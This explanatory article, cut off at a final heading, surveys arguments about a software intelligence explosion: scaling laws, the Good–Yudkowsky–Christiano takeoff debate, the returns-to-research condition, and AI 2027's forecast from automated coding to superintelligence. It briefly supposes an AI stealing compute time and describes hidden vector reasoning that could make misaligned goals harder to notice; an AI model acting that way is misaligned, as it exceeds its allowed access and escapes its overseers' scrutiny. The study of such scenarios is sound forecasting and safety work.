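# Software intelligence explosion without a new AI paradigm

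## Why gradual scaling was expected to bring a slow takeoff

A software intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. The idea that machines might design better machines goes back to the 1960s, and for decades the people who took it seriously mostly pictured a kind of AI that nobody had yet built. Developers have instead advanced AI by scaling up one basic technique step by step. Many observers concluded from this gradual progress that AI would need many years to pass from human ability to something far beyond it. Scenarios such as AI 2027, a 2025 narrative forecast, reject that conclusion.

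### Compute, software and scaling laws

Today's leading AI systems come from deep learning. Engineers set up a large network of simple units connected by billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The results improve with more compute and better software. Compute means computing hardware and the calculations it performs. Developers divide it between training compute, which produces a model, experimental compute, which is used to test ideas, and inference compute, which runs finished models. Software means everything that improves AI apart from more chips, including algorithms, training methods, data, code and the tools around a model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*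 and note that a company can use a software advance almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Software gains take many forms, so they are usually compared by algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. This can be measured for the compute used to train a model (training efficiency) or to run it (inference efficiency). Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times as many chips as last year, and a training method that needs half the compute for the same result, has eight times the effective training compute.

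The empirical reason for expecting smooth progress lies in what researchers call scaling laws. When they train a series of ever larger models by one method and plot the error of each against the compute that went into it, the points fall close to a simple curve:

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the model's average prediction error, C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 per cent of the remaining error above the floor. Developers can therefore fit the curve on small models and forecast the error of a much larger one. A better training method has the same effect on error as extra chips, so it makes sense to plot error against effective compute.

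Prediction error is not the same as ability, however. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the takeoff dispute, describes an exchange between two commenters. Matthew Barnett observed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The essayist Gwern replied that GPT-3 had gained abilities nobody had forecast from that trend, and that no one could have told from the curve where a useless model would become useful. The post also gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it climbs from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark, but when it climbs from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is constant. Scaling laws are thus evidence of smooth progress in prediction error, and expecting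 the same smoothness in the abilities people care about requires a further assumption.

Here, takeoff means the period from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts from months to about a year, and a slow one lasts many years. Continuous scaling means progress through more compute and many small software improvements, all within deep learning. A paradigm change would replace today's large trained networks with a system that learns in a fundamentally different way. How long takeoff lasts and what kind of AI produces it are separate questions, but much of the older debate conflated them.

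### From Good's argument to an abrupt takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, so his argument did not depend on abandoning neural networks.

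In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Good's premises include no figure for how long each generation takes or how much it improves on the last, so a loop that took twenty years per generation would also satisfy them.

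In a December 2008 blog post, *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre for work on the risks of advanced AI, compared an investor who spends the interest on a bond with one who uses it to buy more bonds. The first investor's total return grows linearly, as y = mt. The second investor's wealth follows dy/dt = my and so grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). Accumulating knowledge has produced roughly exponential growth even though human brains have stayed much the same. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms also uses its gains to improve the system that produces them. Yudkowsky expected this process either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", slang for an extremely rapid rise, because only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace humans could follow. A reader objected in the comments that m can take any value,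 so the equation sets no threshold between fast and slow growth. The objection is correct about that equation, since the timescale depends on the strength of the feedback, which has to be estimated separately.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepted that the matter was quantitative and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky sketched three similar futures for AI. In a "fizzle", extra intelligence brings smaller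 and smaller gains. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", an AI improves its own software, or buys or steals time on existing machines, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

That last detail sounds like a software intelligence explosion in today's sense, but Yudkowsky did not expect the AI to be a larger version of the systems then in use. On his view, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, the first transformative AI would not be GPT-3 with more parameters, just as the Wright brothers did not succeed by giving an earlier failed aeroplane four times the wingspan. Someone would have to discover how to make a machine truly intelligent. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, describes the typical scenario of that time, in which a small team with very little compute saw its system go from unimpressive to superintelligent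 within days, weeks or perhaps months. Fast takeoff was expected to come from a new kind of AI, so anyone who doubted that such an AI would appear also had a reason to doubt that takeoff would be fast.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The best-known case for a slow takeoff came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. World output now grows by just under 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. A slow takeoff in this sense still ends in explosive growth, but Christiano ruled out reaching it without an intermediate stage in which weaker AI had already transformed the world.

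The argument has two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. The worse version would therefore arrive first and change the world before the better one was built. Christiano thought that the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

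Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human species. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly and will pick up easy gains as they appear. Yudkowsky granted that deliberate work on generality would change the curve, but saw no reason why it should produce a long period in which AI was economically powerful but not yet dangerous. Christiano is more convincing about the analogy, because evolution is a poor model of a firm looking for customers, but the weakness of the analogy does not establish how AI will develop.

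They also disagreed about self-improvement, an issue closer to the modern debate. Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it, so the acceleration will build up gradually. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean five days as easily as five years, and that a nuclear reactor behaves very differently when each fission causes an average of 1.001 further fissions rather than 0.999. Both can be right, because a weaker system can precede each stronger one even if the intervals between them shrink until the whole sequence fits into a few months.

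World output is also an imperfect measure of takeoff. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, so AI could advance a long way before economic statistics reflected it. Conversely, useful but limited AI might double world output over four years before a very fast research loop began. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, even if going from automated research to vastly superhuman AI took six months.

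### The supposed link

Scaling laws and Christiano's point about weaker versions combine into an argument that many people have found persuasive, often without setting it out in full:

1. AI capability follows effective compute smoothly, with no sudden jumps.
2. Compute grows only as fast as chip production and budgets allow.
3. A weaker version of every system comes first, and people put it to use.
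4. Therefore no sudden jump occurs, and the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes years.

Smooth scaling is a reasonable basis for expecting no sudden jump, provided that it holds for real abilities as well as for prediction error. It does not show that takeoff would last years, because effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and chips and money limit only physical compute. A slow takeoff follows only with a further premise, seldom stated by those who defend the argument, that software improves at roughly the steady pace human researchers have set.

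The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how fast training efficiency improves. Suppose, for illustration, that physical compute and training efficiency each double once a year. Effective compute then grows a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, in five years. If training efficiency instead doubled ten times a year while physical compute still doubled once, the same growth would take about eleven months. Capability would pass through the same levels in the same order, but in less time.

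Tom Davidson reached a similar view with a model of takeoff he built for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. As he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, capabilities in the model rise continuously with training compute and work on better algorithms, without any sudden discovery. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, gives the model's forecast of about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and up to another year to significantly superhuman AI. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

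Past experience supported the premise of a steady human pace. People did nearly all AI research, and Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. But a rate that is steady under steady conditions can change when the conditions do. Yudkowsky had made this point to the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in an exchange that Yudkowsky describes as partly hypothetical. If a doubling takes human engineers a year and a half, simple division suggests that engineers who thought a million times faster would need 47 seconds. The real figure would be far longer, since factories and experiments would not speed up to match, but there is no reason to expect it to remain a year and a half, because the old rate reflected how much thought people were putting into the problem.

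Automated AI research would change that input for software. If AI systems take over the search for better algorithms, training methods and data, each gain yields more or better researchers for the next round, without a wait for new chips. Chan and colleagues think this loop could compress years of AI progress into months or less, though they call their evidence preliminary.

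## The feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

In the feedback loop, AI models do research that improves AI software, and the better software supplies more or better AI researchers. Successive rounds get shorter if the research workforce grows faster than new improvements become harder to find, and longer if it does not.

### One round of the loop

In the first step, copies of a model do what a human research team does. They pick an idea, write the code, run a test on the company's experimental compute, read the result and decide what to try next. AI research suits this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can quickly test whether a change helps.

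The second step produces the software gains. Many kinds of gain don't change a network's architecture, the basic layout of its units and connections. A better training recipe (the settings, schedule and mix of data for a training run) reaches the same performance with less compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, so progress depends partly on good environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. AI systems can help build these environments, and can also write synthetic data to train their successors. Inference costs less when engineers store a model's numbers less precisely, or train a small model to imitate a large one.

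Other gains come from the tools around a model, such as a web browser or a program that runs several copies of it on one problem. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report that a single innovation in tools, prompts or the final stage of training often improves performance in some domain as much as five times more training compute would, and occasionally as much as closer to a hundred times more.

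The loop does not need a new AI paradigm, though Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the possible software advances. Eth and Davidson base their case on business-as-usual improvements, with no sudden jump in ability. Some of these improvements have low limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already work at 50 per cent efficiency, no amount of research can more than double their speed. An AI that was good only at this sort of work would cause a burst of growth that then stalled.

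In the third step, the company turns its gains into research labour. Inference efficiency does this most directly, because if each copy needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. With better training efficiency, the company can build either a cheaper model of the same ability or a more capable one at the same cost. After GPT-3.5, OpenAI mostly took the first option with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the second with GPT-4.

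The workforce could grow very quickly this way. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of this. If software improvements alone cut the price at a rate in that range, the number of automated researchers would take between eight months and two years to grow a hundredfold. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

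### How many researchers the chips could run

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that can train such a model can also run it many times over. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the resulting workforce from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stands in for one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the workforce:

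10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, or 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of human researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 article by a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is wide mostly because it is hard to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at perhaps 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would imply 80 million workers. But OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and at that rate the same chips could run only 2.4 million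 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI also stressed that its count applied only to tasks AI could already do. Chan and colleagues assume that AI capable of expert-level research will need no more compute to run than today's systems. That assumption may be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that an early system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect gains in inference efficiency to close such a gap soon afterwards. The figure of 20 million is best read as what the hardware would allow if a company used all its inference compute for research, although most of it now serves customers.

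### Why full automation is not enough

A very large workforce speeds up research, but the research need not keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's argument on the grounds that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on something AI cannot supply.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary field in which all progress comes from papers. The field starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double inference efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers because the easy ideas have gone, two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

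If each doubling instead takes only 50 per cent more papers than the one before, the second needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes 75 per cent as long as the one before. Ideas become harder to find in both cases. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

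### Deriving the condition

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this balance in 1995, to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers adjusted for how good and how fast they are. The equation leaves out compute and data for simplicity.

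The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, they make progress less than twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. Phil Trammell raises the same problem for automated research in a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, arguing that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results.

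The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, and makes the role of β easier to see:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed team, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the last. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. When labour doubles, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, which is enough to support an increase in A by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Each doubling of research labour therefore pays for λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is the returns to software research, r:

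r = λ/β

Eth and Davidson define r in terms of cumulative research input, meaning all the work that people or machines have ever done in the field. The two definitions give the same value of r when labour grows at a steady exponential rate, because cumulative input then doubles as often as labour does.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties it to the software itself. If doubling software quality doubles the effective number of researchers, then E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on how many chips the company has and how much compute each researcher needs. Substituting kA for E gives:

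dA/dt = A^(1−β) (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A. If λ is greater than β, the exponent λ − β is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Since λ > β is the same as λ/β > 1, a fully automated loop accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

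The size of the starting workforce enters the formula only through k, which multiplies the growth rate at every level of A. If the estimate of 20 million were off by a factor of ten, that would change how fast the loop runs at the start, but not whether it then accelerates. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so how sharply the loop accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

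The equation itself is open to doubt. Eth and Davidson defend it by arguing that researchers find the easier ideas first, and that many technologies have improved roughly exponentially as research effort has grown, but they describe most of this support as speculative or indirect. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more critical in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They argue that Jones wrote his equation for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no limit on how much research can go on in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though long experiments could not finish in that time.

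These objections weaken forecasts of particular dates more than they weaken the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition without assuming that the exponents stay constant. In their version, a self-sustaining acceleration is under way whenever a 1 per cent improvement in software, counting all its effects on research, raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

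### Does twice the efficiency mean twice the researchers?

Much of the argument depends on the step from E to kA. The step is sound for inference efficiency, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run. But researchers have mostly estimated r from training efficiency, which doesn't necessarily improve at the same rate as inference efficiency.

One reason is how language models scale. Developers get the best results from a given amount of training compute when they increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Suppose a discovery lets them reach the same performance with a model half the size. Running the model then takes half as much compute. Training it takes a quarter as much, because the smaller model needs half as much data and half the compute to process each piece of it. Training efficiency has risen fourfold, but the same chips can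 run only twice as many AI researchers.

If every gain were of this kind, E would grow with the square root of A, and acceleration would require r to exceed 2. Eth and Davidson doubt that this is typical, because other improvements affect only how efficiently a model runs. They also cite an OpenAI study of image recognition in which inference efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. The study gives their view some support, though image recognition systems are very different from AI systems that do research.

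The assumption is weaker still when a company uses its training gains to build a more capable model. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one better researcher. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, greater capability could add much more to research than the equation allows. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence could lower r, as Ho and Whitfill note.

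Eth and Davidson deal with the problem by counting a capability gain as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as a doubling of efficiency would. E = kA then holds by definition, but estimates of r from training efficiency no longer apply directly, because they use a different unit. Cunningham and colleagues instead keep the links separate, multiplying the returns to research by two further terms. One is how much capability rises with training efficiency, and the other is how much research effort rises with capability. The product has to exceed 1. This approach seems better because it treats the uncertain link as something to measure. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the last term, and their rough calculation suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

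Ord draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. He argues that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers keeps growing but their ability stays fixed, and does not model the growth of intelligence itself. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

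### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of how long training efficiency now takes to double through software improvements alone.

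The growth rate has to rise by 31 per cent about eight and a half times to become ten times as high. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software quality has risen about 500-fold, and what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks.

In the opposite case, λ = 0.8 and β = 1, so r is 0.8. The difference is now −0.2, and each doubling takes 2^0.2 times as long as the last, or about 15 per cent longer. AI systems still do all the research and their number still doubles each time, but the larger workforce does not quite make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The table shows both cases from the same starting point.

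| Doubling of software quality | Length if r ≈ 1.4 (months) | Total time if r ≈ 1.4 (months) | Length if r = 0.8 (months) | Total time if r = 0.8 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

The same 500-fold improvement takes less than a year and a half in the accelerating case and more than six years in the slowing one. The two are hard to tell apart after a single doubling, because the second doubling takes 3.4 months in the accelerating case and 5.2 months in the slowing one, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference.

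The 17-month figure depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in Jones's model. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lowers β to about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. If the number of researchers grew only with the square root of training efficiency, the original exponents would produce no acceleration, and each doubling of efficiency would take about 24 per cent longer than the last. In the equation, each gain also speeds up research immediately, whereas training a new model can take months.

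### The one-time speed-up

Full automation would speed up progress immediately, whatever the value of r. When AI systems take over, the software is only as good as it was the day before, but research labour jumps from thousands of people to the equivalent of perhaps millions. The growth rate is multiplied by the increase in labour raised to the power λ, so a thousandfold increase with λ = 0.8 would make progress about 250 times as fast.

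Hardly anyone expects a jump of that size, because the experiments would still have to run on the same chips. Eth and Davidson put the current doubling time of both training and inference efficiency at about six months and guess that automation might cut it to a month or two, a three- to sixfold speed-up. Automation would also arrive in stages, so part of the jump would come before AI could do every task. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months doesn't include a jump, because their calculation starts from today's pace.

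Whether software progress slows or accelerates after the jump depends on r. Eth and Davidson assume a doubling time of one month when full automation begins, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing further. They compare this roughly with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

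A loop that is slowing down can therefore still be fast. In a more extreme example of theirs, software first doubles in three days and r is 0.9. Progress then slows, but the first year still brings about 30 doublings, or five years' worth at the recent rate. A loop can also meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and still be slow. If λ exceeded β by only 0.05 and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the loop would need about ten years to become ten times faster.

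Eth and Davidson estimate a 30 to 60 per cent probability of a software intelligence explosion, assuming that the stock of hardware stays fixed once AI can do all the research and that nobody acts to prevent it. They base this estimate on past data, from which they conclude that AI software has probably doubled more often than the research effort behind it. They then lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, because that progress came while compute was growing rapidly.

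## How AI 2027 gets from automated coding to superintelligence within a year

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and has a superintelligent AI by December. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and its team included the forecaster Eli Lifland (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). In a companion document, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind those nine months. Assuming that training compute stays fixed, they arrive at a median of about one year from automated coding to superintelligence. They pick out four levels of ability, guess how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next, and work out how much AI help would shorten that time. Most estimates of r instead fit a growth equation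 to past data.

### The four milestones

The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the coding part of AI research at least as well as the company's best engineer. To meet the exact definition, the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its top coder. People still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste.

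A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth five times the median researcher's, the AI's is worth 25 times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence requires a similar lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

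Kokotajlo and Lifland give each milestone an AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone (80% interval) | Median date (80% interval) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
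| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of no gap; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

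Adding up the central estimates, the forecast packs about 118 years of human research into roughly 13 months.

### How 19 years become three and a half months

The company's human researchers, with the same chips and no AI help, would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. With a constant multiplier of 25, the work would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. With a constant multiplier of 250, it would take less than one month.

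In the forecast, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, by the same percentage for each equal step of progress. If x is the share of the gap already crossed, the multiplier is 25 × 10^x, and the total time is:

T = 19 × ∫₀¹ dx / (25 × 10^x) = (19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

The gap takes about three and a half months to cross, 2.7 for the first half and less than one for the second. By the same method, the 95 human years of work between a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence take just under two months, because the multiplier is already 250 when that work begins.

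The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of cumulative research raises the value of an AI's work by a fixed factor. They put the research needed to match the company's median researcher at 10 human-only years, and to reach a superhuman AI researcher at 5 more. Cumulative research therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is defined as twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which takes another 19 years of work.

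The result is sensitive to that guess of 5 years. If the step took 10 years, total research would double from 10 to 20 and then have to double twice more, to 80. The gap would be 60 human-only years, and crossing it would take about eleven months instead of three and a half. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 25 years for the step, which is the main reason the ranges in the table are so wide. Even those ranges leave out uncertainty about the multipliers, because the simulation varies only the human-only times.

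### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder might write code a hundred times as fast as people do, but its multiplier is only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate this figure by multiplying their guesses for several effects. A company with almost instant coding could concentrate its chips on its most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5). But identical coders might share blind spots, which could slow progress (0.8 to 1). The product is 5.8, and they settle on 5.

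A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They relied instead on two calculations based on surveys. The first estimates the effect of everyone at the company working 30 times as fast with the same chips. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers thought that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60 per cent of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for research at leading companies, extended it to a thirtyfold shortage, and got a net speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because all of them would be as good as the best human. They then roughly halved the result because the workers would be copies of one another, which gave 26. The second calculation started from a survey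 of five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gave 24.

The two results agree closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5 for talent. It comes from eight friends of the forecasters who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. Better research taste alone would account for a factor of 3.25. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher. This step assumes that the returns to talent seen among a few hundred people continue far above the best of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the last increase, an eightfold rise to 2,000, a rough estimate.

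They also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch about the first two gaps. The forecasters expected it to take 0.55 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and another year to get to a superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected about 0.3 years for each gap. By the forecasters' estimates, it would take about a year and a half after the superhuman coder just to reach the third milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher.

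A disclaimer added in December 2025 says the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The calculation clearly shows what would have to be true for takeoff to last a year, but its prediction that takeoff will last a year is only as reliable as the handful of guesses and very small surveys it is based on.

### Existing methods or a new architecture?

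Until early 2027, OpenBrain in AI 2027 mostly does more of what AI companies were already doing in 2025. It trains a model called Agent-2 on synthetic data, on recordings of people doing long tasks, and by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of problems. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help make two breakthroughs that produce Agent-3, the superhuman coder.

The first breakthrough in AI 2027 lets a model reason in vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between a neural network's layers. The language models of 2025 reasoned at length by writing out their thoughts as text and reading them back. A token of text carries only about 17 bits of information, while a vector contains thousands of numbers. In the scenario, Agent-3 feeds these vectors directly back into its early layers. This could carry more than a thousand times as much information from one step to the next as text does.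 Agent-3 also stores its long-term memories as vectors. AI 2027 calls this internal language "neuralese".

Researchers at Meta published a version of the idea in 2024. According to AI 2027, no leading company appeared to have put it into its best models yet, because it makes training less efficient. A model that reasons in text can learn to predict every word of a known sentence at the same time. With neuralese, each step needs the vector from the step before, so the calculations have to run one after another. AI 2027 guesses that better techniques would make neuralese worth the lost efficiency by April 2027.

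The second breakthrough, iterated distillation and amplification, is older. Developers use extra compute to let a model think for longer or to run many copies of it, and keep the best answers. They then train a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned this way. In the scenario, models have become good enough at judging work that developers can also use the method on tasks without a clear right answer.

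This second advance is plainly incremental. Neuralese, by contrast, changes the architecture, since it alters the path that information takes through the network and gives up much of the parallel training that made language models efficient to scale. It is still not a new paradigm, because Agent-3 remains a large network that learns from data and from success at tasks. The scenario also doesn't depend on neuralese. AI 2027 allows that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still think in readable English, which would make it much easier to notice if they were pursuing the wrong goals.

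The later models are harder to classify. Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher of September 2027, uses new learning algorithms and needs far less compute to learn, though still about 4,000 times as much as a human brain. It is also close to the limits of its design. Its successor, Agent-5, is "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved". The scenario therefore includes something close to a paradigm change, which the last stage of the loop may need, but AI systems discover it after they have taken over the research.

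The takeoff forecast gives a 30 per cent chance that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher requires solving a scientific problem, such as learning from much less data, and not just engineering. It estimates that people alone would need about five years to solve such a problem. In the December 2025 post that launched the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of existing systems, trained on far more varied and longer tasks, could automate all or almost all of AI research. He expected paradigm shifts to follow soon afterwards.

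### The successor model

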